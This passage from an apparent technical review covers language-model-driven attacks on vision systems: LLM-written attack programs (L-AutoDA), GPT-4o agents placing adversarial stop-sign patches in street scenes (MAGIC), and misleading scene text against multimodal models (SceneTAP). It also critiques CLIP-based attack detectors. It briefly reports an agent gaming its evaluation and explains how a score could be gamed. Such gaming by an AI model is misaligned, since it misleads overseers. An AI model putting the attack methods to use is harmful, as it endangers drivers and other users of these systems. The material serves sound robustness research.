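| Attack | Mean distance after 2,500 queries | After 5,000 | After 10,000 | Success after 2,500 queries | After 5,000 | After 10,000 |
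|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 1.91 | 1.09 | 0.45 | 14.7% | 26.2% | 65.5% |
| HopSkipJump | 2.05 | 1.28 | 0.90 | 9.2% | 16.1% | 24.6% |
| L-AutoDA's winner | 1.52 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 80.3% |

The winner has the lowest mean distance throughout, but it succeeds on almost no images within the first 5,000 queries because its distances shrink at a similar pace on all images. After 2,500 queries, its distances have a standard deviation of only 0.13, against 1.27 for the Boundary Attack, which has already succeeded on the easy images but has a higher mean because of the hard ones. An attacker limited to 5,000 queries per image would do better with the Boundary Attack.

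The search did not penalize this slow early progress, because it scored programs only on their distance after 8,000 queries. Guo and colleagues also suspect that the program trades early speed for better results beyond 8,000 queries.

The winner's lead over the Boundary Attack is also smaller on new images. In the search's own scoring, after 8,000 queries, its mean distance was 36% lower, at 0.25 against 0.39. On the 1,000 new images, after 10,000 queries, its distance was 23% lower. This comparison assumes that the 0.25 and 0.39 come from the eight images used in the search. A caption in the paper says they come from 1,000 images, but then both attacks would have ended up further from the originals after 10,000 queries than after 8,000, and the outer program never accepts a step that increases the distance.

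The baselines may have been weak. HopSkipJump came out two years after the Boundary Attack and was meant to need fewer queries, yet it does worse than the Boundary Attack at every query count in the table. L-AutoDA's first generation also beat HopSkipJump, which Guo and colleagues attribute partly to the small number of images used in the search. Unfavourable settings for HopSkipJump would explain both results. The comparison also leaves out AutoDA, L-AutoDA's direct predecessor, so it cannot show whether a language model finds better attacks than the older kind of search.

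It also leaves out Sign-OPT, another attack from 2020, and anything as recent as *ADBA* (2024). ADBA compares two directions by going the same distance along each and checking which one still fools the model, which avoids the queries that other attacks use to locate the boundary exactly. L-AutoDA could not have discovered this trick, because its language model controls only the choice of the next point, not how the attack uses its queries.

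The biggest gap is that Guo and colleagues searched for attacks and tested them on the same ResNet-18. Fu and colleagues searched with a small, fast model, then tried the resulting attacks on larger CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, where they performed about as well as the best human-designed attacks. L-AutoDA's winner uses nothing specific to ResNet-18, so it will probably work on other classifiers too, but it is unknown whether it would still beat the Boundary Attack on them. The balance between its forward step and its noise also depends on the number of pixels, so larger images may need a different balance.

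### What the automatic score has to do

This kind of search needs a score that a computer can calculate with little computation and no human supervision. In L-AutoDA, scoring one program took 64,000 queries, and scoring 200 programs took about 13 million. That is manageable for a small classifier on the researcher's own hardware, but sending that many queries to a commercial service would be expensive and easy to notice. An attacker would have to run the search on their own model and hope that the winning program also works on the real target, which is why the missing test on a second model matters.

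Making the score measure the right thing also takes work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve, Google's system for evolving programs with a language model, to improve probes. Probes are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. The evolved programs' gains over the starting program were smaller on test data than during the search. A typical project involved a small trial run, a check on held-out data, and debugging to find out why the held-out results were worse, followed by a larger run.

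One remedy for such overfitting is to make the scoring harder. *RAISE* (2026), which covers the automatic design of problem-solving rules in general, searches for cases on which a candidate program does badly, so that a program cannot score well by fitting a few convenient examples. The equivalent for attacks on image classifiers would be to score each program on several models, including defended ones, and at more than one query budget. Each addition makes scoring take more computation, though. Using four models instead of one would have raised L-AutoDA's 13 million queries to more than 50 million.

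A program can also get a good score without being a good attack. For example, if the scoring program passes each candidate the original image instead of a copy, a candidate could overwrite the original with the current adversarial image and get a distance of zero, a perfect score. Guo and colleagues report no such case, and a scoring program can prevent this by measuring the distance from its own copy. The agents in *Claudini* made most of their progress by recombining existing attacks, and in one run the agent began gaming the evaluation once it ran out of real improvements.

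Recombination can be a good way to find stronger attacks. In *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave language models existing optimisation algorithms to start from. They then used a very simple search that keeps one program, generates one variant and retains the better of the two. This method had the best average rank in five of six settings against six other language-model methods, some with much more elaborate searches. L-AutoDA started without any existing attacks, and Guo and colleagues name starting from existing attacks as a promising next step.

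The originality of a stronger attack makes little difference to someone testing a defence. It matters more to the claim that language models can invent attacks, and L-AutoDA's winning formula is weak evidence that they can.

### Searches since L-AutoDA

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used a language model to search for new attack programs against image classifiers. Dong and colleagues list programs among the things an evolutionary search can evolve, but the image-classifier attacks they compare evolve perturbations, pixel positions or masks that select pixels. *Blind Spot Navigation* (2025) was inspired by L-AutoDA but uses its language model to evolve concepts, such as things a picture might show, that cause vision-language models to make errors. Other attacks use genetic search to choose the words of a description for an image generator.

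The evidence on image classifiers therefore still rests on an experiment in which GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, wrote one short function. Repeating the experiment with a current model would take few resources, and having that model write the whole attack would test whether it can devise something like ADBA's shortcut.

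## Adversarial images and patches made from descriptions

L-AutoDA's programs start from an existing photograph and search for an adversarial image close to it. An attacker can also describe a scene in words and have an image generator draw it. The attacker can then vary what the picture shows, such as the weather or an animal's posture, and find errors that involve changes far larger than any pixel budget allows.

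Fog, for example, might mix 30% light grey (0.8) into every pixel. A dark pixel of 0.1 would become 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31, a change of about 54/255, or nearly seven times the usual limit of 8/255. An attack that stays within that limit can't produce this image, yet a person still sees an ordinary picture of a horse in a field. The description also helps the classifier's developer, because "fails on horses in fog" is easier to act on than a pattern of pixel changes.

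### A search over prompt words

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, built a search of this kind to attack animal classifiers:

1. A sentence template fixes the animal and leaves slots for seven attributes, including number, colour, posture and weather. The weather slot has eight possible words. If every slot had eight, the template would allow 8⁷, or about 2.1 million, descriptions.
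2. The search begins with 20 descriptions made of random words. Midjourney, a commercial text-to-image model, draws several images from each.
3. The target classifier labels the images, and each description p gets a fitness score.
4. Descriptions with higher scores are more likely to become parents. A child takes each word from one parent or the other, and every word has a 1% chance of changing to another word for the same slot.
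5. The program takes the lowest-scoring description, picks two of its words at random and deletes them from the vocabulary.
6. The loop runs for eight generations, or until the success rate is high enough.

The fitness score is

F(p) = ASR(p) + λ · SEM(p).

ASR(p) is the attack success rate, the share of images made from the description that the classifier gets wrong. SEM(p) is the CLIP similarity between the images and a plain caption such as "a photo of a cat". This term is meant to keep the animal recognisable. The weight λ was 0.1.

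A genetic algorithm chooses the words, and Midjourney generates images from them. GPT-4 can write the vocabulary for a new subject, using the animal list as an example, but is not used after that. No generative multimodal model is used to examine the images or choose what to try next. The attacker needs only the classifier's labels, not its weights.

Deleting words (step 5) is crude, because a useful word can turn up in a bad description, but it reduced the queries needed for a 70% success rate from 201 to 127. If each query produces one image, a search with DALL·E 3 would cost about $15 instead of $24, at the $0.12 per image that Zhu and colleagues quote.

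They tested two versions of ResNet-101, an image classifier, on 160 images per animal for most of the settings below:

| Source of the descriptions | Errors, ImageNet version | Errors, version fine-tuned on the ten animals |
|---|---|---|
| Animal's name only | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| Random words | 36.5% | 29.3% |
| Systematic combinations of words | 37.6% | 31.5% |
| Genetic search | 84.7% | 85.7% |

Random words alone cause errors on about a third of the images, because the filled-in template often describes a strange scene. The search more than doubles that rate. Its success rate against the ImageNet version ranges from 77% for chickens to 96% for horses.

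### Which words caused errors

Zhu and colleagues counted the words and phrases in the descriptions used to make 198 misclassified images, drawing only on the most successful descriptions. "Green" was in the descriptions for 61.0% of the images, "stretching" for 53.3%, "two" for 50.5% and "foggy" for 46.3%. "Wearing clothes", "humid" and "wearing a pair of glasses" were each used for more than a third.

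A high count does not prove that a word causes errors. The successful descriptions share ancestors, so a harmless word can spread because it appeared alongside a harmful one. Zhu and colleagues therefore put the frequent words into 12 new descriptions. The classifier misclassified 72.9% of the 48 resulting images, which confirms that the words cause errors as a group but does not separate their individual effects.

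Their test on real photographs is more convincing, since it involves no image generator. They searched Google for scenes such as a stretching cat or a horse in fog and collected 50 photographs. The classifier got 42% of them wrong, compared with 14% of 50 photographs they found by searching for random words. Some of the weaknesses therefore also exist in real photographs, although the attack works about half as well on them.

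The frequent words also worked against a classifier that assigns people to racial groups, which had an error rate of 53.3% on images made with those words and 25.0% on images made with random ones. The "correct" answer is the group named in the prompt, so an image that Midjourney drew ambiguously also counts as an error.

### Transfer between generators and classifiers

Descriptions found with Midjourney also worked with other image generators. They produced errors on 93% of Midjourney's own images, 63% of DALL·E 3's, and 73% to 90% of images from five others. Descriptions found with Stable Diffusion, an open-source generator, transferred less well to the commercial ones, with error rates of 53% to 58%.

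The finished images transferred even better between classifiers. Images optimised against a ResNet fooled eleven other classifiers, including two adversarially trained ones, 86% to 92% of the time. Adversarial training usually covers small pixel changes, so it unsurprisingly offered little protection here.

Images optimised against one vision transformer fooled it 95% of the time and fooled another classifier, Inception v3, 99% of the time. The classifiers may share a difficulty with recognising animals in unusual scenes, or the images may no longer show the animal clearly, in which case a person would get them wrong too. Transfer rates alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

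### Agents that design and place a patch

The genetic algorithm changes words without regard to why a description failed. *MAGIC* (Xing, Chung and colleagues, 2024) instead uses GPT-4o to design adversarial patches for street scenes. The aim is a patch that an object detector reports as a stop sign but a person sees as abstract art. Such a patch could make a self-driving car brake suddenly on a motorway.

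MAGIC builds on an earlier method, the natural denoising diffusion attack (NDDA). NDDA uses an image generator to make a stop sign but changes one or more of the features people recognise it by, which are its shape, colour, text and pattern. Detectors often still identify the result as a stop sign. Xing and colleagues found that these images, used as patches, lose much of their effect when placed in a street scene. YOLOv5, a widely used detector, identified one patch as a stop sign with a confidence of 0.80 in one scene and missed it in another.

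MAGIC divides the work among three agents, all of which run on GPT-4o:

- The generation agent writes a text prompt, from which Stable Diffusion draws a patch.
- The deployment agent receives a photograph of the scene, divided into numbered regions, and chooses the patch's position and size.
- The examination agent reviews the combined image and suggests changes for the next round.

The review depends on two numbers. The target detector gives its confidence D that the patch is a stop sign, and a separate language-model call gives a naturalness score E between 0 and 1. The system accepts the patch only if

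D ≥ θ and E ≥ δ,

where θ and δ are fixed thresholds. The examination agent also works from written rules that explain NDDA's trick of altering the recognisable features. GPT-4o is therefore applying a known attack to a particular scene.

The digital tests used six photographs from nuImages, a driving dataset, and 50 patches per scene. An attack counted as successful if the detector reported a stop sign with a confidence above 0.5. MAGIC succeeded 84% of the time, averaged over the six scenes and three detectors. The best NDDA variant in each scene averaged 45% with random placement and 49% when MAGIC's deployment agent placed the patch. Xing and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.8 in one scene, where MAGIC succeeded 59% of the time and the best NDDA variant 29%.

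MAGIC had an advantage in this comparison because it could test a patch on the detector and try again, while each NDDA patch got a single attempt. An attack that works 45% of the time would succeed at least once in three independent attempts about 83% of the time (1 − 0.55³). Much of the gap could therefore be due to retries rather than GPT-4o's understanding of the scene. A fairer baseline would generate several NDDA patches per scene and keep the best one.

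The ablation, in which Xing and colleagues removed parts of the system, also suggests that feedback from the detector matters a great deal:

| Version | Success in scene 1 | Success in scene 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generation agent only | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| Generation and placement | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| Generation and feedback on the detector's result | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Full system | 80.7% | 84.0% |

The last step adds about 35 percentage points, but it introduces the placement agent and the naturalness check together. The placement agent added little to NDDA patches or to the generation agent alone. It may work better with feedback, or the naturalness check may cause more rejections and therefore more attempts.

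For the physical tests, Xing and colleagues printed patches and photographed them at a bus stop, on a road beside a college and in a few other places. The detectors were generally less confident than in the digital tests, but all the patches at the first two sites still fooled YOLOv10, the newest of the three detectors. In another test at the bus stop, a patch still worked at viewing angles of up to 45 degrees. These results are individual demonstrations rather than success rates, and the tests did not cover night-time, varied weather or noisy cameras.

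### Misleading text that fits the scene

Writing a wrong answer into a picture can also mislead a model. *SceneTAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to plan such text and targeted four generative multimodal models that answer questions about images: LLaVA, InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-v2 and GPT-4o itself.

GPT-4o receives the picture, the question and the correct answer. It chooses a plausible wrong answer, picks a region where text could appear, and writes a caption for a diffusion model. After GPT-4o reviews this plan, the diffusion model draws the text into the scene. Unlike MAGIC, the system gets no feedback from the target model, so its success depends on how well GPT-4o predicts what will mislead that model.

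| Text in the picture | Wrong answers, two-choice questions | Wrong answers, open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 47.2% |
| Words across the centre | 29.1% | 47.9% |
| Words in the margin | 26.5% | 47.4% |
| SceneTAP | 44.3% | 62.1% |

The first row shows that the models answered almost half of the open-ended questions wrongly without any attack, so the 62.1% is an increase of about 15 points. For GPT-4o on questions about driving scenes, the error rate rose from 47.1% to 73.4%. If every question it originally got wrong stayed wrong, the text overturned about half of its correct answers. On simple object recognition, its error rate rose only from 0.2% to 7.8%. GPT-4o can thus plan text that misleads GPT-4o itself, but much less reliably when the object is in plain view.

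The averages may be slightly off, because MiniGPT-v2's four error rates for recognising visual attributes are identical to its four for counting objects, which looks like a copying error. The simpler attack outperformed SceneTAP once, when words across the centre fooled LLaVA on object recognition 43.8% of the time, compared with 39.4% for SceneTAP.

In an ablation on LLaVA, Cao and colleagues found that the choice of words helped the attack on open-ended questions, and that placing the words near the relevant object helped further. Moving them to a more natural-looking position slightly reduced that gain. When they printed the text for four real scenes and photographed the scenes again, the images still misled the models. The method works less well in places such as natural landscapes, which have no surface where writing would look normal.

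Multimodal models also write test inputs that probe whether other models' safety training holds.

### Does the image still show the true class?

An image made without a pixel budget may not show what it is supposed to. If Midjourney draws a "cat" that looks like a fox and the classifier labels it "fox", the classifier is right, but Zhu and colleagues count the label as an error in their success rate. Similarly, if people would call one of MAGIC's patches an odd-looking stop sign, the detector has hardly made a mistake.

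This problem is harder with text in a scene because people also use signs as evidence. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, a freezer has an ice-cream advertisement on its door, and the attack adds the word "veggies" to the wall above it to push the model towards the answer "vegetables". A person seeing that sign might also conclude that the freezer held vegetables. Cao and colleagues do not report asking people the same questions about the altered pictures, so some of the attack's successes may be reasonable answers to misleading evidence.

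Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, wrote a formal definition for attacks that modify an existing image. Besides the usual requirements, that people keep the original label and the model gets it wrong, the altered images x′ must look about as real as the originals x:

|E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ,

where R is a person's rating of how real or modified an image looks, E is the average, and Δ is a small tolerance.

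An image can keep its label and still look altered, as a picture of a bright green cat does. Keeping the label may be enough for Zhu and colleagues, who aim to find conditions that confuse a classifier. An attacker who wants to avoid notice also needs the image to look real.

Zhu and colleagues ran their search with and without the CLIP term and asked ten volunteers to score how strongly 50 images from each version showed the intended animal. The average score was 8.1 out of 10 with the term and 3.3 without it. The searches for both sets ran until the success rate exceeded 70%, so a search can reach a high success rate with images that barely show the animal.

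It is unclear why the CLIP term had such a large effect. With eight images per description, one more misclassification raises the fitness by 0.125. At λ = 0.1, the similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1, would have to fall by 1.25 to cancel that increase. Unless the program rescales the similarity, the term as described could do little more than break ties. The average rating of 8.1 also doesn't show how many of the images people would label correctly.

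Other studies asked people for labels directly. In *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (2023), 60 people labelled 200 images, with the option to answer that they did not know. They named the true class for 94% of the adversarial images made by modifying real ones, but for only 70% of those generated from scratch. All the images generated from scratch had fooled the classifier, so 30% of those apparent successes were doubtful. If the same share applied to Zhu and colleagues' images, their 84.7% success rate would fall to about 59%.

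Generated images do not always have this problem. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes an attack that changes the internal variables of an image generator. Three workers labelled each of 4,800 images, mostly of scenes such as rooms and buildings, and their majority vote matched the intended label 99.2% of the time. In *Defuse* (2021), annotators agreed slightly less on generated digits from regions where the classifier made errors than on other generated digits, which suggests that some of the errors involved ambiguous pictures. The rate of invalid images depends on the attack and the classes, so it has to be checked in each study.

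### People and multimodal models as judges

Human studies are slow and expensive, so a multimodal judge is attractive. Fazlija and colleagues compared how people and GPT-4o judge whether an image looks altered. In their study, 346 people each rated 50 real and 50 adversarial images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), and GPT-4o rated the images on the same scale. The adversarial images came from six attacks that modified ImageNet photographs to fool an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

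| Attack | Method | Fooled the classifier | Human rating, real images | Human rating, adversarial images | GPT-4o rating, adversarial images | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion model | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29% |
| ACA | Diffusion model | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61% |
| SemanticAdv | Recolouring | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89% |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion model | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 | −1.51 | 89% |
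| cAdv | Recolouring | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90% |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolouring | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 | −1.50 | 95% |

None of the attacks passed Fazlija and colleagues' equivalence test, which requires positive evidence that two averages are close. They used this test because a study with too few people could miss a difference that exists. They allowed a difference of 0.2 points between real and adversarial images, and even AdvPP's was 1.1. But the raters had been told about common image modifications and were looking for them. A driver who passes a patch on the street would be less attentive, so failing this test doesn't mean that bystanders would notice.

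GPT-4o ranked the attacks in much the same order as people did. The rank correlation was 0.83 when the attacks were ordered by the gap between real and adversarial ratings, although six attacks is a very small sample. GPT-4o also rated 96% of the real images positively. Standard image-quality metrics did far worse. Natural Color Fool, the attack people found easiest to spot, got the best score on Fréchet distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images.

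However, GPT-4o fails on AdvPP, the attack that matters most. On average, people rated AdvPP's images as probably modified, while GPT-4o leaned towards real and flagged only 29% of them. A researcher who relied on GPT-4o would conclude that AdvPP's images look almost natural.

This weakness is more serious when the judge is part of the attack. If each AdvPP image has a 71% chance of going undetected by GPT-4o, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts goes undetected is about 97%. MAGIC keeps revising until the naturalness score passes a threshold, and Xing and colleagues then report that score as a result. Its patches average 0.89 to 0.99, against 0.20 to 0.40 for randomly placed NDDA patches, but the system has already rejected the patches with low scores. Xing and colleagues give no human ratings for comparison.

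SceneTAP's naturalness scores have a similar problem, since GPT-4o both plans the text and grades it against ten criteria, such as lighting and perspective. Even so, SceneTAP's images met only 4.7 to 6.1 of the criteria on average, compared with 0.1 to 3.3 for images with text in the centre or margin.

Judging which class an adversarial image shows is a different task from detecting that it was edited. *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks* (2023) is more relevant to the first. It describes attacks that make an image generator draw a different object from the one requested. Three people judged whether each of 200 images matched the original text or the attacker's. Of the automatic judges compared, InstructBLIP agreed with them best and was then used to judge the full set. However, the attacks targeted the generator, so the images were not designed to mislead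 a judge.

Researchers use model judges anyway because they are cheaper. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that a full human study costs about $293 per attack, while GPT-4o can rate all 2,966 images for about $4.90. At that price, a researcher can have GPT-4o discard obviously altered images during development and pay people to rate a random sample of the final ones.

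## Detection from image-text similarity scores

The altered images that GPT-4o rated had changes that people could also see, such as new colours. A perturbation of 8/255 is usually too faint for people to notice, but it still changes the numbers that an image-text model such as CLIP computes from the image. Several detectors apply a test to those numbers and keep the image-text model frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed.

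The published scores for these detectors depend on which model the attack targeted. Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues (*Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models*, 2025) and Krakover, Levi and colleagues (*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, 2026) attacked ordinary image classifiers and used CLIP, which was not attacked, for detection. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, 2026) and Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (*GeoDetect*, 2026) attacked the image-text model itself.

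Attacks designed to change CLIP's output usually change it more than attacks on a separate classifier, which affect CLIP only as a side effect and may give the detector little change to measure. A detector that scores 98% against attacks on CLIP is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 92% against attacks on another classifier.

### Multi-Shield: comparing two labels

Multi-Shield, the system of Villani and colleagues, uses the least of CLIP's output. It runs the target classifier and CLIP on the same image and gives an answer only if they agree. Each class i has a prompt Pᵢ, such as "Picture of a dog", and h(x, Pᵢ) is the cosine similarity between the image and that prompt. If the classifier chooses class j, the rejection score is

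R(x) = maxᵢ h(x, Pᵢ) − h(x, Pⱼ).

The score is zero when CLIP also prefers class j. Multi-Shield then returns the classifier's label, and otherwise it abstains. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which every photograph shows a dog:

| Image | Classifier's label | Similarity to "dog" | Similarity to "cat" | R(x) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | dog | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0 | "dog" |
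| Same photograph, attacked | cat | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.02 | Abstains |
| Clean but blurred photograph | dog | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.01 | Abstains |
| Attacked, and CLIP is fooled too | cat | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0 | "cat" |

The blurred photograph is a false alarm. An operator could avoid it by abstaining only when R(x) exceeds 0.015, which would still stop the attack in the second row. Villani and colleagues treat the size of R(x) as a measure of disagreement, but their rule depends only on whether R(x) is above zero, so they report accuracies instead of a ROC-AUC.

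They tested Multi-Shield with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks that needs no manual tuning, at a budget of 8/255. The attack targeted only the classifier. The figures for robust classifiers below are averages over the individual models:

| | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, five robust classifiers | ImageNet, four robust classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images correct, classifier alone | 94.8% | 88.8% | 73.9% |
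| Clean images correct, with Multi-Shield | 92.7% | 87.0% | 66.2% |
| Attacked images correct, classifier alone | 0.0% | 59.4% | 21.6% |
| Attacked images correct, with Multi-Shield | 0.0% | 59.0% | 20.8% |
| Attacked images rejected | 91.8% | 32.6% | 67.7% |
| Attacked images given a wrong label | 8.2% | 8.4% | 11.6% |

Villani and colleagues count an abstention on an attacked image as a success. They therefore report a robust accuracy of 91.8% for the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with Multi-Shield, although it gets none of the attacked images right. Multi-Shield can only withhold answers, not correct them. Abstaining is useful if a person can take over, but less useful if the attacker just wants to stop the system from working, since a perturbation that triggers an abstention does that too.

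The method also needs class names that CLIP can associate with images. Villani and colleagues note that it may perform poorly with labels such as "Class 1".

### Clean images that Multi-Shield rejects

Multi-Shield lowers accuracy on clean images by 2.1 percentage points for the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and by 7.1 to 8.0 points for the ImageNet classifiers, although the paper's text gives the ImageNet loss as about 6%.

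Villani and colleagues equate this loss of accuracy with the share of clean images wrongly rejected, but it leaves out clean images that the classifier mislabels and Multi-Shield then rejects. For example, one ImageNet classifier labels 75.1% of clean images correctly. Multi-Shield accepts only some of these, equal to 67.1% of all clean images, so it rejects at least 8.0% of clean images. If it also rejected every image the classifier mislabeled, the total would be 32.9%. Users may be glad not to receive those wrong answers, but an operator who investigates every rejection as a possible attack would have up to four times as many false alarms as the loss of accuracy suggests.

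Multi-Shield gives a correct answer only when CLIP also ranks the correct class highest, so it can't be more accurate than CLIP. On Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, it reduced the accuracy of three classifiers from about 97% to about 90%. On STL-10, which has only ten classes, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so there are many more ways for the classifier's and CLIP's predictions to differ on a clean image.

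The CIFAR-10 result also comes from a version of CLIP fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. That version is in effect a second specialised classifier, and some of the benefit may come from adding any accurate second model. Adversarial examples often transfer between ordinary classifiers, so CLIP's different training could make it a better check than most other models. Villani and colleagues didn't replace CLIP with an ordinary classifier to test this.

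Deep neural rejection, which checks whether a classifier's internal features at several layers look normal, did better than Multi-Shield on the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. It scored 96.1% against 91.9%, counting abstentions as successes. On three robust classifiers, Multi-Shield scored 13 to 19 points higher than deep neural rejection. All of these results come from attacks that ignore the detector, and Multi-Shield does much worse when the attack also targets CLIP.

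### A4D: similarity to descriptions of damage

Multi-Shield reduces CLIP's output to a preferred class. A4D (Attack- and Architecture-Agnostic Adversarial Detector), by Krakover and colleagues, instead uses ten similarity scores and does not need the classifier's label or the class names.

Krakover and colleagues observed that a perturbation computed against another classifier still moves an image's CLIP embedding, and that the embeddings of attacked images tend to move in a similar direction. An embedding can move measurably and still be closest to the same class, so this finding need not conflict with Multi-Shield, which relies on CLIP's prediction staying the same after the attack.

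A4D measures the movement as follows:

1. It uses ten prompts that describe damaged images, including "An image with noise", "An image with corrupted pixels" and "An image that contains tampering".
2. CLIP computes the similarity of each prompt to each of 200 clean images from the dataset that the detector will work on.
3. For each prompt, A4D subtracts the average similarity and divides by the standard deviation. A value of 2 then means "two standard deviations above a typical clean image".
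4. Principal component analysis finds the direction v₁ in which these ten-number descriptions of the clean images vary most.
5. A new image gets ten standardised similarities ũ in the same way. Its score is s = ũ · v₁, and higher scores are more suspicious.

As an invented example, suppose clean images have an average similarity of 0.20 to the prompt "noise", with a standard deviation of 0.01, and 0.18 to "corrupted pixels", with a standard deviation of 0.02. An image with similarities of 0.23 and 0.22 then has standardised values of 3 and 2. If v₁ weights both prompts equally, at 0.71 each, the image scores about 3.5, while the average clean image scores zero.

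The procedure fits its parameters to clean images alone, and principal component analysis determines a direction only up to its sign. The vectors v₁ and −v₁ explain the variation equally well but rank images in opposite orders. The natural choice is the sign that raises the score as images get more similar to the descriptions of damage, but Krakover and colleagues don't say how they chose it.

Attacks do not necessarily move images in the direction in which clean images vary most. Still, principal component analysis worked slightly better than simpler ways of combining the prompt scores in a comparison on one classifier. Its average ROC-AUC over seven attacks was 92.5%, compared with 91.5% when using the highest score and 91.0% when using the mean. These small differences suggest that most of the signal comes from the prompts themselves.

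### Which attacks A4D detects

Krakover and colleagues attacked four separate classifiers trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Besides FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, they used the basic iterative method (BIM), which is closely related to PGD, and Square, a black-box attack based on random search. Carlini-Wagner (CW) and DeepFool look for a small perturbation that changes the label instead of using up a fixed budget. A4D's ROC-AUC was as follows:

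| Target classifier | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | BIM | CW | DeepFool | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 78.0% | 77.6% | 93.6% | 92.5% |
| ResNet34 | 94.7% | 98.0% | 96.8% | 96.3% | 86.3% | 85.6% | 95.6% | 93.3% |
| DeiT-Small | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.4% | 97.8% | 77.3% | 78.6% | 97.8% | 92.5% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 93.8% | 95.4% | 97.9% | 83.2% | 62.8% | 63.5% | 98.2% | 85.0% |

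The averages hide a sharp difference between attacks. Against ConvNeXt-Tiny, A4D does only a little better than chance on CW and DeepFool.

Krakover and colleagues explain this by the shape of the perturbations. CW and DeepFool perturbations follow the edges of objects, while the others look more like random noise, to which CLIP is sensitive. Size could also matter, because their measurements show that embeddings move further as the perturbation budget grows, and attacks that make the smallest sufficient change may move them less. Testing all perturbations at the same size would separate the two explanations.

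If A4D mainly responds to noise, a much simpler noise detector should do well on the same attacks, and on FGSM it does. A wavelet method, which estimates noise from fine image detail without an image-text model, matches A4D at 99.6% against Wide-ResNet and scores 99.6% against ResNet34, where A4D scores 94.7%. A4D is clearly better on other attacks. The wavelet method scores between 57% and 70% on Square and is at chance on CW and DeepFool. *FeatureLens* (2025) also uses no image-text model, and trains a small classifier on 51 ordinary image features. Such methods are a useful baseline for any detector built on CLIP.

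Another comparison, with a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, is less favourable to A4D than the paper suggests. This detector measures how far an image's features inside the target classifier lie from the clean average, relative to the normal variation among clean images. It needs access to the classifier's internals, so it has more information than A4D. Krakover and colleagues say that A4D comes second on average against ConvNeXt-Tiny, behind a version of the Mahalanobis detector tuned for each attack. But A4D's average of 85.0% includes its good result on AutoAttack, and they did not run the Mahalanobis detector on that attack for this classifier. On the six attacks used to test every method, A4D averages 82.8%, which is also slightly below the 83.4% of a Mahalanobis detector not tuned for each attack.

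### How zero-shot is A4D?

A4D never trains on adversarial images, but they influenced its design because Krakover and colleagues chose the prompts by hand according to how well each performed on a validation set. "An image with noise" is among the ten prompts, while "A noisy image" surprisingly hardly separated clean from attacked images for any attack, and no one could have known which to use from clean images alone.

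They also chose the method for combining the prompts using a validation set that contained attacked images. The validation results against DeiT-Small match the main results for that classifier to two decimal places. Either the same images were used for both or someone copied a row, so the DeiT-Small results are weak evidence of how well the method works on new data. The results for the other three classifiers don't have this problem, and two of them are about as good as those for DeiT-Small.

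CLIP's training data may also have included some standard test images. To check for this, Krakover and colleagues included StreetSurfaceVis, a collection of road-surface photographs published after CLIP. However, their main results table doesn't give separate figures for it.

A4D is presented as the first attempt to use CLIP for this kind of detection. That is true only among detectors that need no training and no knowledge of the attack or the classifier. Multi-Shield had already used CLIP to reject attacks, and *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had introduced a CLIP-based detector with learned prompts and small trainable additions to both encoders.

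### Response profiles: 43 features from 70 prompts

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector uses much more of CLIP's output than A4D. It compares each image with 70 general prompts, which fall into seven categories: animal, vehicle, person, food, object, scene and plant. The prompts describe ordinary content instead of damage, and the dataset's class names play no special role. Let s be the list of 70 similarities. The detector condenses it, together with a few measurements of altered copies of the image, into 43 features:

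- Thirty features describe the categories. For each one, the detector records the total positive similarity, the mean, the spread and the maximum, which makes 28. The other two describe how evenly the total is divided among the categories.
- Eight features describe whether related prompts get similar scores.
- Two features compare the similarities in the two strongest categories with those of clean images, using a squared Mahalanobis distance.
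- Two features measure how much CLIP's output changes after a slight shift, blur or change of contrast.
- The last feature is the length of the image embedding. As the paper defines the embedding, its length is always 1, so this feature would carry no information unless the program measures the length before normalisation.

One of the two features that describe the division among categories is the entropy

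H = −Σₖ mₖ log mₖ,

where mₖ is category k's share of the total similarity. H would be 0 if one category had everything and log 7, or about 1.946, if all seven had equal shares. In the paper's worked example from CIFAR-10, H is 1.923 and the top two categories are only about one percentage point apart. Raw similarities barely distinguish between categories, even for a picture of a single object. The detector has to find attacks in small deviations from an almost even pattern.

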